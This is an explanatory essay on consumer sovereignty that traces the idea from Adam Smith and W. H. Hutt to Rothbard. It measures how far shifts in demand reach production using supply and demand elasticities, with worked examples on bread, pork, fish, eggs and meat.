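# Consumer sovereignty and demand elasticity as measures of how far human preferences direct production

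## What consumer sovereignty claims, and why it needs a measure

Consumer sovereignty is the claim, in economics, that what people want to buy decides what gets made. When a shopper pays $4 for a loaf of white bread, a baker, a miller and a wheat farmer have already done their work, and on this claim they did it because people like her want white bread. Suppose that she and a few thousand neighbors come to want rye instead. The bakeries may switch to rye, and after a season farmers may sow more of it. Or the bakeries may keep baking white bread and sell it for $3 a loaf. The shoppers choose freely and all the bread sells in both cases, but their change in taste alters what the economy produces only in the first.

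Most real markets presumably fall somewhere between these two, so the useful question is how much production moves. Elasticities, which measure how strongly the quantity bought or made responds to a price, already give economists many of the tools to answer it. The people who argued over consumer sovereignty mostly did not use them.

### From Adam Smith to W. H. Hutt

The usual starting point is Adam Smith's maxim in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that consumption is "the sole end and purpose of all production", which he thought too obvious to need proof. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production* reprints the passage. Smith was attacking mercantilism, the trade policy of his day, which in his view almost constantly sacrificed the consumer's interest to the producer's. He was arguing that production ought to serve consumers and that under mercantilism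 it often failed to, although the line reads like a description of how economies work when quoted alone.

The idea is much older than the name "consumers' sovereignty", which William Harold Hutt, an English economist who taught for most of his career in Cape Town, popularized in his book *Economists and the Public* (1936). Hutt considered the consumer sovereign as long as he has not, as a citizen, handed over to political institutions the power he can use through "his power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". Reviewers struggled with the idea. Desmarais-Tremblay, in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* (2020), quotes the *Economic Journal*'s reviewer, L. M. Fraser, who could not understand what the phrase meant, and the economist Jacob Viner, who thought the familiar "individual" sovereignty would have served Hutt better. In the *Economic Journal* in 1940,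 Hutt redefined consumers' sovereignty as the controlling power that free individuals exercise, in choosing between ends, over "the custodians of the community's resources", wherever those resources are scarce. This definition at least identifies who has control and over whom. The custodians are whoever owns or runs the land, the machines and the labor, including workers.

Hutt wanted to know why consumers should hold so much power over production. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that he paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare or the efficiency of markets. His main answer was that the arrangement keeps a society stable. Market forces affect everyone impersonally, he thought, so people have less reason to resent them than to resent a ruler's orders. He also drew on an older comparison between buying and voting. In 1905 the American economist Frank Fetter had described the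 market as a democracy "where every penny gives a right of vote". Hutt knew that pennies are spread less evenly than votes. Fellner and Spash (2014), in *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal Thought*, note that he called for public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes as conditions for consumers' sovereignty to work as he wished. For Hutt, then, the term described an ideal against which real economies could be compared.

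### Production and welfare

"Consumer sovereignty" can also mean that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare. This is easy to confuse with the claim that consumers direct production, because people who believe both usually state them together, but either can be true without the other. For example, cigarette output may closely follow the purchases of smokers who wish they had never started. The claim about production would then hold for tobacco, even though these smokers would deny that their purchases serve them well.

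Waldfogel (2005), in *Does consumer irrationality trump consumer sovereignty?*, compared what people buy for themselves with what others give them, and found that their own purchases yielded between 10 and 18 percent more value per dollar. This is fair support for the claim about welfare, at least in a simple setting. It has no bearing on the claim about production, because people might well choose better for themselves than their relatives do even if producers ignored every purchase.

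Hutt separated the claim that consumers direct production from the claim that their purchases reflect what they need. As Persky observed, Hutt's defense of consumers' power did not require consumers to be rational or to know themselves, and Hutt had grave doubts on both counts. He thought that other people mold most of our tastes. Elasticities can help to measure the first claim, which is about what causes production.

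### How the claim became true by definition

Fraser also complained that Hutt's doctrine favored buyers' preferences over producers'. Suppose a baker dislikes making rye bread. His customers want rye and would pay more for it, but he keeps baking white loaves for a smaller income because he enjoys the work. The producer's preference, rather than the consumers', seems to have determined what he bakes.

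Hutt replied that the baker is himself a consumer here, because he consumes the pleasure of baking white bread and pays for it with the income he gives up. In effect he has outbid his customers for his own labor. Hutt matched consumption to ends and production to means, so anyone who pursues something for its own sake is consuming, whatever his trade. Everyone is therefore both a consumer and a producer. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2016) gives the line from the 1936 book as: "As a 'consumer', each directs. As a 'producer', each obeys."

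This reply is flawed because it works against every possible counterexample. Murray Rothbard, an economist who favored free markets at least as strongly as Hutt, made the objection in the Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty*: on Hutt's usage, sovereignty "by definition, always obtains". If every baker refused to make rye bread and customers who wanted it went without, consumers would still be sovereign, because the bakers' refusal would itself count as consumption. Rothbard accepted that the term could be defined this way, but he thought the definition useless for analyzing a market, where what matters is whether buyers or sellers get their way.

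Rothbard also objected that Hutt treated consumer sovereignty as both a fact and an ideal. Hutt defined it so that it always holds, then accused some producers of violating it. In Hutt's view, an owner who keeps his land idle because he likes the view is acting as a consumer, but one who does so to drive up the price is frustrating the public. The same person may have both motives, and Rothbard doubted that any outsider could separate them. He proposed speaking instead of each individual's sovereignty over his own person and property. Producers who want money must please buyers, but they are free to value other things more than money.

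Rothbard seems right about the definition, but his replacement leaves the factual question unanswered. We can know that bakers are free to refuse without knowing how many do, or how much rye bread the town gets.

A related difficulty affects the Austrian school, the tradition of Ludwig von Mises in which Rothbard worked. It claims that in a pure market economy entrepreneurs always act in consumers' interest, and that consumers' wants alone explain where resources go. Fellner and Spash remark that proponents intend this claim to be testable, but that nobody can test it in practice because nobody knows people's preferences beforehand. If preferences are inferred only from what people ended up with, they will always match the outcome.

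The claim that consumers direct production could turn out false, as any claim about the world must, provided it concerns a quantity that might be large, small or zero. Hutt came close to saying this in a statement quoted by DBx (2019) in *Quotation of the Day*, that economists can measure the achievements of the productive system only by "the extent to which they represent a response to consumers' will". He meant this as a standard for judging economies, but one could also try to quantify the extent of the response.

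### Influence as a response to an outside change

Philosophers and statisticians have worked out what such a number would have to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the view that one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is a "surgical" change that can affect the second thing only through the supposed cause. In the standard example, a barometer's falling needle reliably predicts a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause a storm.

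The influence of consumers' preferences on production is the change in production that follows when something external changes what people want and the other causes of production stay the same. If such a change means buyers would take 200 more rye loaves a day at the current price, and bakers end up making 200 more, production has risen by as much as demand. If bakers make no more than before, consumers have had no influence on the quantity of rye bread, however freely they chose what to buy.

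The "from outside" condition rules out using a hot summer to test how ice cream production responds to taste. Heat makes people want ice cream, but it also lowers cows' milk yield, so it affects production in a second way. A medical finding about the fiber in rye would be a better test for bread. The condition also excludes a taste that bakers created by advertising. J. K. Galbraith challenged the whole idea of consumer sovereignty because producers can create tastes in this way.

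The other causes include the weather, the tax on flour and the design of ovens, but not the price of bread. A higher price is one of the main ways a change in taste reaches the baker, so holding it constant would block the influence we want to measure.

This also partly answers the complaint that nobody knows people's preferences beforehand. One only needs to know roughly how far some outside event has changed what people want, not everything they want. That can be hard to find out, but it is an ordinary empirical problem.

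Comparing what people buy with what producers make doesn't show whether consumers are sovereign, because the two can agree even when preferences have no influence on production. Jerome Rothenberg's encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty* describes such a case, in which a central authority decides by its own judgment what to produce and then sets prices so that everything sells. For example, an official in charge of a town's bread might like white bread and order 1,000 white loaves a day, which sell out at $4. If the townspeople come to prefer rye, he can cut the price to $3 and the 1,000 white loaves will sell out again. Purchases equal production both before and after the change in taste, but the town's preferences have no influence on which bread is baked.

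Rothenberg also imagined the reverse, an authority that learns what people want through questionnaires or votes and directs resources accordingly. Such an official would have bakers making rye soon after tastes changed, although he had not learned of the change from purchases. Before tastes change, the two towns could have identical sales records. A bakery that throws away one loaf in ten but switches to rye within the week responds to its customers far more than the first official does, even though its output matches what they want less exactly.

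Free choice among products is no better a sign that consumers influence production. Rothenberg gives the example of a television viewer who thinks he votes for programs by watching them. The sponsor who pays for the programs responds to sales of his own product, so viewing affects the schedule only if it goes along with buying that product, or to the extent that the sponsor believes it does.

### Demand, supply and elasticity

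To trace a change in taste through a market, one needs to separate it from everything else that affects sales. Economists start from the demand curve, which shows how much buyers would buy at each price if their tastes, their incomes and the prices of other goods stayed the same. Suppose the people of one town would buy 1,000 rye loaves a day at $4 and 950 at $4.40. If bakers raise the price to $4.40 and sales drop to 950, buyers have moved along the curve. Their tastes haven't changed, and they are buying less because of the price. A demand shift is a change in how much they would buy at the same price, such as a rise to 1,200 loaves a day at $4 after the finding about fiber comes out.

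Sales figures alone do not show whether a change in sales came from preferences or price. If a town goes from buying 1,000 loaves of rye to 1,050, people may like rye more, or the price may have fallen.

The price elasticity of demand, e_d, is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises 1 percent. Economists often write it with a minus sign, but here it is positive. In the town, a 10 percent rise in the price of rye bread cuts purchases by 5 percent, so e_d is 0.5. Economists call demand inelastic when e_d is below 1, and buyers then spend more at the higher price. The town's buyers spend $4,180 a day on rye bread instead of $4,000.

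Rothbard argued that a seller can gain by holding back output and charging more only if demand is inelastic, and that demand is inelastic only because consumers choose to go on buying. If they really minded, he reasoned, they could boycott the seller. This is plausible for rye bread but not for insulin, where a low elasticity of demand (e_d) may mean that buyers have no alternative rather than that they are content.

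Income elasticity is the percentage change in purchases when buyers' incomes rise 1 percent and prices stay the same. If incomes in the town rise 10 percent and purchases rise from 1,000 loaves to 1,020 with the price still at $4, income elasticity is 0.2. Extra income shifts the demand curve even if tastes stay the same, so a shift alone doesn't prove that preferences have changed.

For producers, the elasticity of supply, e_s, is the percentage rise in the quantity produced when the price rises 1 percent. If bakers produce 1,150 loaves instead of 1,000 when the price rises 10 percent, e_s is 1.5. If the baker who dislikes rye will not switch to it at any price, he lowers e_s. Hutt and Rothbard could have agreed on the figure, whatever they called his behavior.

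Preferences are harder to observe than prices or loaves, so economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. Suppose a shopper has $4 to spend and finds a white loaf and a rye loaf at $4 each. If she takes the rye, she has shown that she likes it at least as well as the white. This inference assumes that she knew what she was buying, and it covers only the goods that were on the shelf and that she could afford. Nobody bakes rye in the first official's town, so if she buys a white loaf there, her purchase is no evidence of whether she would have preferred rye.

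## How much of a change in demand reaches production

When the finding about fiber comes out, the people of the town would buy 1,200 rye loaves a day at $4 instead of 1,000. The bakers are still baking 1,000, so some customers go home without bread, and the bakers raise the price. The higher price makes extra baking worthwhile and puts off some buyers. It stops rising at $4.40, when the bakers bake 1,150 loaves a day and buyers want the same number. Demand at $4 rose by 200 loaves a day and production rose by 150, or three quarters of the change in demand.

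Bakers do not make the other 50 loaves because nobody wants them at $4.40. Some of the people who stop buying at that price may have eaten rye for years. When other consumers buy less, they cancel part of the newcomers' influence on the bakers.

### The share that gets through

Economists generalize this story with an equilibrium displacement model. They start with a market in equilibrium, introduce an outside change and calculate the new equilibrium price and quantity. This takes only the elasticities, not the full supply and demand curves. The steps below follow the teaching notes *Equilibrium Displacement Models*, except that e_d is positive here.

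Let D be the demand shift, the percentage by which people would buy more at the old price. Let p and q be the percentage changes in price and quantity that follow. Buyers want D percent more, but they cut their purchases by e_d percent for every 1 percent that the price rises:

q = D − e_d × p

Producers' costs and methods have not changed, so they respond only to the price:

q = e_s × p

The market settles when purchases equal production. Setting the two equations equal gives the change in price:

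e_s × p = D − e_d × p

p = D / (e_s + e_d)

Putting this price change back into the producers' equation gives the change in output:

q = D × e_s / (e_s + e_d)

The share of a demand shift that becomes a change in production is k = e_s / (e_s + e_d). In the town, e_s is 1.5 and e_d is 0.5, so k is 0.75. A 20 percent increase in demand raises the price by 10 percent, or 40 cents, and output by 15 percent, or 150 loaves.

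The same share applies whether changes are measured in loaves or percentages. CORE Econ's *Shifts in demand and supply* derives it for straight-line supply and demand curves. If each $1 rise in price makes buyers take b fewer units and producers make d more, then when people want one more unit at every price, output rises by d / (b + d). The town's buyers take 125 fewer loaves per dollar and its bakers bake 375 more, which again gives 0.75. Output rises by less than one loaf because the extra demand raises the price, and people then buy less than they would have at the old price.

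The name "cumulative elasticity factor" appears in *Cumulative elasticity factor derivation*, by Animal Charity Evaluators, an organization that rates animal charities. The paper derives k for a fall in demand, but k is the same for a rise. The derivation treats the supply and demand curves as straight over the range of the change, so if they bend, the formula is exact only for very small shifts. The error is usually tolerable. If both of the town's elasticities stayed constant along curved lines, a 20 percent rise in demand would raise output by 14.7 percent, while the formula gives 15. A doubling of demand would raise output by 68 percent, while the formula gives 75.

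### No response and full response

If producers cannot change their output at all, e_s is 0 and so is k. Extra demand then only raises the price. Much of farming is close to this over short periods. *Agricultural Price Analysis and Outlook*, a survey of the field, cites the economist Karl Fox's estimate, from data for 1922 to 1941, that events of the previous year determined 95 percent of a calendar year's pork production.

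*Understanding Hog Production and Price Cycles*, by Futrell, Mueller and Grimes, explains that the delay arises because farmers normally want three to six months of good profits before they expand their herds, and another nine to ten months pass between breeding and market. Farmers who want bigger herds also keep back young females for breeding instead of sending them to slaughter, so a rise in demand can at first reduce the supply of pork.

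At the other extreme, producers can make any amount at the same cost per unit. If the price rises above that cost, they expand or new firms enter until the price falls back to it. The elasticity of supply is infinite, k is 1, and the whole shift in demand reaches production. McGraw Hill's textbook account places this case in the long run, when all existing and potential firms have identical costs. Real industries tend to fall short of it, for instance because good rye land runs out.

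k is also 1 when buyers will not cut back at any price, provided that producers respond at least a little. Patients who need insulin are close to this. If e_d is 0 and e_s is only 0.1, a 2 percent rise in need brings forth 2 percent more insulin, but the price has to rise 20 percent first. A full response to demand can therefore be very expensive for the people whose demand it is.

### A worked example with pork

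*Equilibrium Displacement Models* assumes long-run elasticities for American pork of 2.15 for supply and 1.96 for demand, which make k equal to 2.15 / 4.11, or about 0.52. Suppose people come to like pork more and would buy 10 percent more at today's price. The price rises by 10 / 4.11, or about 2.4 percent, and farmers respond by producing about 5.2 percent more pork. The higher price also reduces the increase in what people want to buy by about 4.8 percentage points, from 10 percent to the same 5.2 percent.

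The United States produced 27.3 billion pounds of pork in 2023, so this would add about 1.4 billion pounds a year. The hog price, which is $50 per hundred pounds in the teaching notes, would rise by about $1.22.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity of supply, and the notes give no source for their figure. *Modeling Impacts of Location- and Product-Targeted Demand Enhancement on Pork Producer Profitability* (Lusk and Tonsor, 2024) uses a supply elasticity for hogs of only 0.15. If that figure applied to pork as a whole, k would be about 0.07, and the same change in taste would raise output by 0.7 percent and the price by 4.7 percent.

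That figure is probably too low for retail pork. Lusk and Tonsor put the hog's share of the retail price at between 7.5 and 40 percent, depending on the cut and the city, and they assume that other inputs, such as packing and transport, respond more readily than hogs do. Even so, the gap between 0.07 and 0.52 shows why a quoted value of k should come with how long producers have had to adjust and which stage of production the elasticity describes.

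### Why price-sensitive buyers are not necessarily powerful

Measuring consumer sovereignty, or how far sellers respond to buyers, requires the price elasticity of supply (e_s) as well as the price elasticity of demand (e_d), which measures how buyers respond to sellers' prices. The elasticity of demand can look like a sufficient measure of consumers' power because buyers who stop buying when the price rises seem to have more influence over sellers than buyers who pay whatever is asked.

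For example, the official who always orders 1,000 white loaves has an e_s of 0, so even very price-sensitive buyers have no influence on his order. He can still use e_d to set the price. If e_d is 0.5 and demand falls by 12.5 percent, he can work out that cutting the price from $4 to $3 will sell all 1,000 loaves.

Where producers do respond, a higher e_d lowers k, because buyers' readiness to leave limits the price rise and so gives producers less reason to expand. If the town's rye eaters were much more price-sensitive, with an e_d of 4.5 instead of 0.5, and the bakers stayed as they are, k would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. After the news about fiber, a price rise of 13 cents would drive away enough customers to end the shortage, and the bakers would respond by baking only 50 more loaves.

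### Buying more and paying more

This result reverses if a 1 percent change in taste means that people would pay 1 percent more for the same amount. So far it has meant that they would buy 1 percent more at the same price.

To convert one into the other, start with buyers who would now pay 1 percent more. To them the old price feels like a 1 percent discount, and a 1 percent discount makes people buy e_d percent more. The demand shift D is therefore e_d percent, and output rises by k times that:

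q = e_s × e_d / (e_s + e_d)

For pork this comes to about 1.03 percent, almost twice the 0.52 percent that follows when people would buy 1 percent more.

The teaching notes include the reverse calculation, in which new rules on manure add $1 to the cost of producing $50 worth of hogs, or 2 percent of the price, and output falls by 2.05 percent. An extra dollar that buyers are willing to pay encourages farmers as much as an extra dollar of cost discourages them, so a 2 percent rise in what people would pay for pork would raise output by 2.05 percent.

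Buyers' sensitivity to price varies a lot even within one country. Tonsor and Lusk (2024), in *Consumer Sensitivity to Pork Prices*, estimated demand for pork loin in 50 American markets between 2018 and 2023 and found elasticities from 0.764 to 2.383. The table shows how much of a change in demand would reach production at each end of that range if the elasticity held for the whole country and the elasticity of supply were 2.15.

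| Price elasticity of demand (e_d) | Rise in output if people would buy 1% more | Rise in output if people would pay 1% more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.764 (least price-sensitive market for loin) | 0.74% | 0.56% |
| 1.96 (the pork example) | 0.52% | 1.03% |
| 2.383 (most price-sensitive market for loin) | 0.47% | 1.13% |

The two columns are consistent even though they rank the markets in opposite orders, because "one percent" refers to a different change in each. Where buyers are very price-sensitive, a small rise in what they would pay amounts to a large rise in how much they would buy at a given price. Production therefore increases more, even though a smaller share of the shift in demand reaches it.

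Lusk and Tonsor simulated advertising that made the people of one city willing to spend an extra $100,000 on each of six pork products. Farmers generally gained more when the city's buyers were price-sensitive, and the gain ranged from about $537,000 a year for Raleigh and Greensboro to $1.7 million for Phoenix and Tucson. A reader who knew only that a high e_d lowers k might have expected the reverse.

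The rise in American demand for beef in 2024 can be described in terms of quantity or price. *A Microeconomic Assessment of the US Retail Beef Market* (Coffey and Tonsor, 2025) compares 2024 with 2023, assuming a demand elasticity of 0.479. Its demand curve for 2023 implies that Americans would have bought 27.1 billion pounds that year at the 2024 price of $8.01 a pound. In 2024 they bought 28.72 billion, or 6 percent more. That larger quantity would have sold for only about $7.08 a pound in 2023, so buyers in 2024 were willing to pay 13 percent more for it.

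Both 6 percent and 13 percent are correct figures for this rise in demand. Coffey and Tonsor call their method "back-of-the-envelope" because it treats steak and ground beef as one product and assumes that price sensitivity stayed constant. The shift also includes any growth in incomes and population.

The better measure of how far production follows preferences seems to be k. In a competitive market it always lies between 0 and 1, and it gives producers' response as a share of the change buyers asked for. The willingness-to-pay figure also depends on how large a change buyers asked for. It would be close to zero for insulin, because patients who would pay more still need no more insulin, but that would be a poor reason to conclude that insulin makers ignore their customers.

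### Sellers who set their own price

The model assumes that no single producer can choose the price. A seller with few rivals can, but its power is limited by the elasticity of demand for its own product, which is usually higher than the elasticity for the whole market. If every bakery charges more for rye, people can only buy less of it, but if one bakery does, they can buy it from another.

To sell 1 percent more, such a seller has to cut the price by 1/e_d percent on everything sold. An extra loaf therefore brings in the price P minus P/e_d. The seller gains by expanding as long as this is more than the marginal cost, MC, which is the cost of making one more loaf. Profit is highest where the two are equal:

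P − P/e_d = MC

(P − MC) / P = 1/e_d

The left side of the last line is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner published in 1934. It is 0 when the price equals marginal cost. A bakery whose own e_d is 5 has an index of 0.2, so a loaf that sells for $4 has a marginal cost of $3.20.

The sellers' side matters here too, because customers can switch to another bakery only if it can bake more. William Landes and Richard Posner derived a formula for this in 1981, for a dominant firm with many small rivals. *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power* (Elzinga and Mills 2011) reproduces it. If one bakery sells 40 percent of the town's rye and the townspeople's elasticity of demand is 0.5, its Lerner index is 0.29 when its rivals' elasticity of supply (e_s) is 1.5. If the rivals cannot expand at all, the index is 0.8 and the price is five times marginal cost.

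A high index is weak evidence of monopoly, since firms also need to cover fixed costs. In a 1995 case against Kodak, the US Justice Department's expert estimated an elasticity of 2 for the company's film and inferred that its price was twice its marginal cost. Elzinga and Mills report that the court accepted neither this markup nor Kodak's profits as proof of market power, because the company had enormous expenses besides marginal cost.

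*Rising Markups and the Role of Consumer Preferences* (Döpper, MacKay and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the average Lerner index across 133 categories of American consumer products rose from about 0.45 in 2006 to 0.60 in 2019, as the elasticities for individual products fell by 30 percent. Real prices rose only 2 percent over the period, while marginal costs fell by about 2.1 percent a year, so sellers mostly kept the savings. These estimates assume that firms maximize profit and derive the markups from the elasticities, so they can't be used to test Lerner's formula. They suggest that buyers have less influence over prices than they did, but they don't show whether output has become less responsive to tastes.

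A monopolist can produce less than competing producers would for the same demand. In *Monopolist's Optimal Choice*, Di Tillio describes customers who would buy nothing at €5 and 1,000 more units for each euro the price falls. Each unit costs €2 to make. Competing producers would sell 3,000 units at €2, while a monopolist would make the most profit by selling 1,500 at €3.50.

This example also contradicts Rothbard's claim that restricting output is profitable only if demand is inelastic. Demand is elastic at every price between €2.50 and €3.50, yet raising the price from €2.50 to €3.50 increases the monopolist's profit from €1,250 to €2,250. Revenue falls by €1,000, but costs fall by €2,000 because the monopolist makes 1,000 fewer units.

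If buyers now want 600 more units at every price, competing producers make 600 more and the price stays at €2, while the monopolist makes 300 more and raises the price to €3.80. The monopolist's increase is half as large in units, but both outputs grow by 20 percent. If the demand line is straight, P = a − bQ, and unit cost is a constant c, competing producers make (a − c)/b and a monopolist makes (a − c)/2b, so any parallel shift of the line, which is a change in a, changes both outputs by the same percentage.

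Consumers have less influence under monopoly, even though the percentages match. As a share of what buyers asked for, the response is half as large, with k at 0.5 compared with 1 under competition.

The same monopolist can respond differently to different changes in demand. If the town gains 20 percent more buyers with the same tastes, buyers want 300 more units at €3.50, and the monopolist makes all 300 without changing the price, so k is 1. If buyers instead become more attached to the product, so that they stop buying only when the price reaches €6 and buy 750 more units for each euro below that, they want 375 more units at €3.50. The monopolist keeps making 1,500 units and raises the price to €4, so k is 0. Competing producers would not expand in this case either, because buyers still want 3,000 units at €2.

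For this reason economists say that a monopolist has no supply curve. *No Supply Curve in a Monopolistic Market* (Chen, 2011) illustrates this with demand shifts that change only the price or only the output. There is no single e_s to put into the formula, so one has to find a monopolist's k by observing how output responds to particular changes in demand.

### Quotas

A legal limit on output can reduce k to zero even when producers want to expand. Macmillan's *Effect of a Quota on the Market for Taxi Rides* gives the example of a city that sells licenses for 8 million taxi rides a year. Riders pay $6 a ride, although drivers would provide that many for $4, and the license owners get the $2 difference. If people come to prefer taxis to buses and would take 9 million rides at $6, they still get 8 million. The fare rises, and the license owners collect the increase. If the city also forbids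 fares above $6, riders wait in line instead of paying more.

The drivers' willingness to work does not help predict this. Macmillan's *Controlling Quantities* gives a supply schedule in which drivers offer 7 million rides at $3.50 and 8 million at $4, an elasticity of about 1. An economist who put that figure into the formula would forecast a substantial rise in rides, but the number of rides would not rise.

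The quota stops a rise in demand from increasing the number of rides, but a large enough fall in demand can still reduce it. If people turn against taxis, the fare first drops from $6 toward $4 while the number of rides stays at 8 million. Drivers start to offer fewer rides once 8 million would sell for less than $4 each.

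## Measuring the response in practice: meat, eggs and fish

The town's elasticities are invented, so working out k took only arithmetic. In a real market, an economist usually has to estimate elasticities from records of prices and sales, which is surprisingly hard.

### Why sales records show neither curve

Suppose the town's only records show that bakers sold 1,000 rye loaves a day at $4 one month and 1,150 at $4.40 the next. The news about fiber came out between the two months, while the bakers' costs and methods stayed the same, so both points lie on the supply curve, and the line through them has its slope of 375 more loaves per dollar. Someone who took that line for the demand curve would wrongly conclude that people buy more rye when it costs more.

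Now suppose there was no news, but a flour shortage led the bakers to offer 200 fewer loaves at every price. The price again rises to $4.40, and sales fall to 950. This time only supply has moved, so the old and new points both lie on the demand curve, which shows sales falling by 125 loaves for each dollar the price rises.

If the news and the shortage arrive together, the price rises to $4.80 and sales rise to 1,100 loaves. A line from the original point to this one shows sales rising by 125 loaves for each extra dollar. That figure describes neither the bakers, who would bake 375 more, nor the buyers, who would buy 125 fewer.

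To estimate either the supply curve or the demand curve, economists look for an outside cause, called an instrument, that shifts only the other curve. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, dates the method to the 1920s, and Angrist and Krueger (2001) trace it to P. G. Wright, who wrote of "curve shifters".

Arellano, in *Instrumental Variables in a Market Model*, sets out the algebra for a fish market where rain at sea, z, reduces the catch. In the notation used for the town, where buyers take b fewer units per dollar and producers supply d more, his two equations are:

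buyers: q = A − b × p + u

sellers: q = C + d × p − g × z + v

Here q and p are the quantity and the price themselves, not changes in them. A and C are constants, u is a change in tastes, v is anything else that affects the fishermen, and g is how much each unit of rain reduces what they would supply. Setting the two equal gives the price:

p = (A − C + g × z + u − v) / (b + d)

One more unit of rain raises the price by g / (b + d). Buyers respond only to the price, so the quantity falls by b × g / (b + d). Dividing the fall in quantity by the rise in price gives b, the slope of the demand curve. This works only if rain does not directly affect how much fish people want.

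A change in tastes of one unit raises the quantity by k, or d / (b + d), and the price by 1 / (b + d). The rise in quantity divided by the rise in price is d, the slope of the supply curve. If an economist knew how much more people would have bought at the old price, they could divide the rise in output by that amount to get k without estimating either elasticity, but that amount is much harder to measure than the weather.

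### Storms and the price of whiting

The old Fulton fish market in New York was an unusually good place to measure how demand responds to price. The economist Kathryn Graddy spent almost four weeks there in the spring of 1992, recording what one dealer charged for whiting. The dealer also gave her his inventory sheets, which went back to December 1991. Prices swung widely, from an average of 33 cents a pound on the first Friday in May to $1.75 on the next.

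In *The Fulton Fish Market*, Graddy (2006) attributes most of these swings to the weather, because wind and waves largely determine how much fish boats can catch. She counted a day as stormy if, over the previous three days, waves off Long Island had averaged more than 4.5 feet and winds more than 18 knots. After allowing for the day of the week, she found that the dealer sold 2,371 pounds more on clear days than on stormy ones, at 32 cents a pound less. Relative to his averages over all days, 6,335 pounds and 88 cents a pound, that is about 37 percent more fish at a price about 36 percent lower, which puts the price elasticity of demand at roughly 1.

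Graddy's estimate of the elasticity is about twice as large when she uses the weather as when she uses only daily prices and sales. We would expect this if demand also varied from day to day, because price and sales rise together on days when buyers want more whiting, which hides part of their reaction to price.

Graddy and Kennedy explain in *When are supply and demand determined recursively rather than simultaneously?* that the instrument is needed because dealers can keep some fish for the next day, and how much they keep depends on today's price. The quantity sold therefore depends on the price, even though the night's catch is fixed before the market opens.

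In *The Interpretation of Instrumental Variables Estimators in Simultaneous Equations Models* (2000), Angrist, Graddy and Imbens asked what such an estimate means if demand is not a straight line that shifts without changing slope. An earlier version, *Non-Parametric Demand Analysis with an Application to the Demand for Fish* (1995), describes the result as an average that is "essentially local and context-specific". The figure of about 1 applies to wholesale buyers of whiting, over the range of prices that storms produced. Storms also keep other fish off the market, so buyers would probably respond more strongly if whiting alone became more expensive.

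The study measures only the buyers' side of k. Each morning the boats had already landed their catch, so New Yorkers who suddenly wanted more whiting could get no more than the dealers had on hand, and k was close to zero. Buyers had more influence over a longer period, because fishermen fished for other species when whiting was cheap.

### Newspaper stories and eggs

Measuring how sellers respond to demand requires a change in demand that comes from outside the market. One candidate is Proposition 2, a 2008 ballot measure to stop California's egg producers from keeping hens in battery cages. In *The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California* (2010), the economist Jayson Lusk compared weekly egg sales around San Francisco with those around Dallas, where the main newspaper had not covered the measure. His data ran from January 2007 to January 2009, when the *San Francisco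 Chronicle* published up to 28 articles on the subject.

In San Francisco, the shares of spending that went to cage-free and organic eggs each rose by a little over one percentage point. They changed much less in Dallas. Animal Charity Evaluators used Lusk's model to estimate the effect of one more story in the *Chronicle*. Each week, people in the San Francisco area would want about 2,127 more cage-free eggs, 1,423 more organic eggs and 4,688 fewer conventional ones. They were buying around 5 million conventional eggs a week, so even if the effects of all 28 stories added up, demand for conventional eggs would fall by only 2.6 percent.

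Total spending on eggs rose slightly, from $1.286 million to $1.335 million a week. These figures may seem to imply that people bought fewer eggs in total, but only if spending is assumed to stay the same, since a dollar bought nearly five conventional eggs and about three cage-free ones. Animal Charity Evaluators concluded that the coverage moved people from conventional to cage-free eggs and did not reduce demand for eggs in general.

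The organization used the formula for k to estimate how a change in demand affects production. It gave a range of elasticities because published estimates disagree. For eggs, one study uses supply elasticities of 5 and 10, while an older one estimated 0.942. Lusk estimated demand elasticities in San Francisco of 0.134 for conventional eggs and 1.07 to 2.979 for the other kinds.

The disagreement hardly matters for conventional eggs. Buyers respond so little to price that k is between 0.88 and 0.99, so one more story cuts production by 4,100 to 4,630 eggs a week. For cage-free eggs, k could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.90, so the same story might increase production by 510 to 1,920 eggs a week.

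Lusk measured a change in taste, but nobody measured how production responded. The supply elasticities come from other studies, and k follows from them by assumption. Proposition 2 would also be a questionable instrument for supply, because producers who hear that voters may ban cages have a reason to change their barns even if shoppers' tastes stay the same.

Animal Charity Evaluators did a similar calculation using a study of American meat demand by Tonsor and Olynk (2010). The number of articles linking pork to animal welfare rose by 181 percent between 1999 and 2008, which the study associates with 2.65 percent less demand for pork. With elasticities from the US Department of Agriculture, k is 0.61, so pork output falls by 1.61 percent. For poultry, k is only 0.34, so a 5.01 percent fall in demand reduces output by 1.7 percent.

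This case is weaker than Lusk's because it has no comparison market like Dallas. If Americans were growing more uneasy about farming, that alone could have produced both the articles and the lower demand. The elasticities are also uncertain. For poultry, the department's reports give supply elasticities from 0.07 to 0.4 and demand elasticities from 0.01 to 1.25. Combining the extremes gives a k anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

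### Giving up a pound of meat

The most widely quoted values of k come from *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), in which the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated how much total consumption falls when someone gives up one unit of an animal product. The last column below gives the elasticity of supply as a multiple of the elasticity of demand, calculated from their figures using the formula for k.

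| Product given up | Fall in total consumption | Implied e_s / e_d |
|---|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb | 1.3 |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb | 2.1 |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb | 2.2 |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb | 2.8 |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb | 3.2 |
| One egg | 0.91 egg | 10.1 |

*Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik, 2009) copied these six figures from a draft of the book. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* (Barrett and Raskoff, 2023) gives 0.76 for chicken and 0.56 to 0.91 for the other products, citing page 223 of the published version. The chicken figure and the two extremes therefore match the draft.

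When someone gives up a pound of chicken, the price falls very slightly and other people eat about a quarter of a pound more. Tomasik reports that Norwood and Lusk thought supply was probably inelastic for beef, and to a lesser extent milk, and more elastic for pork, chicken and eggs.

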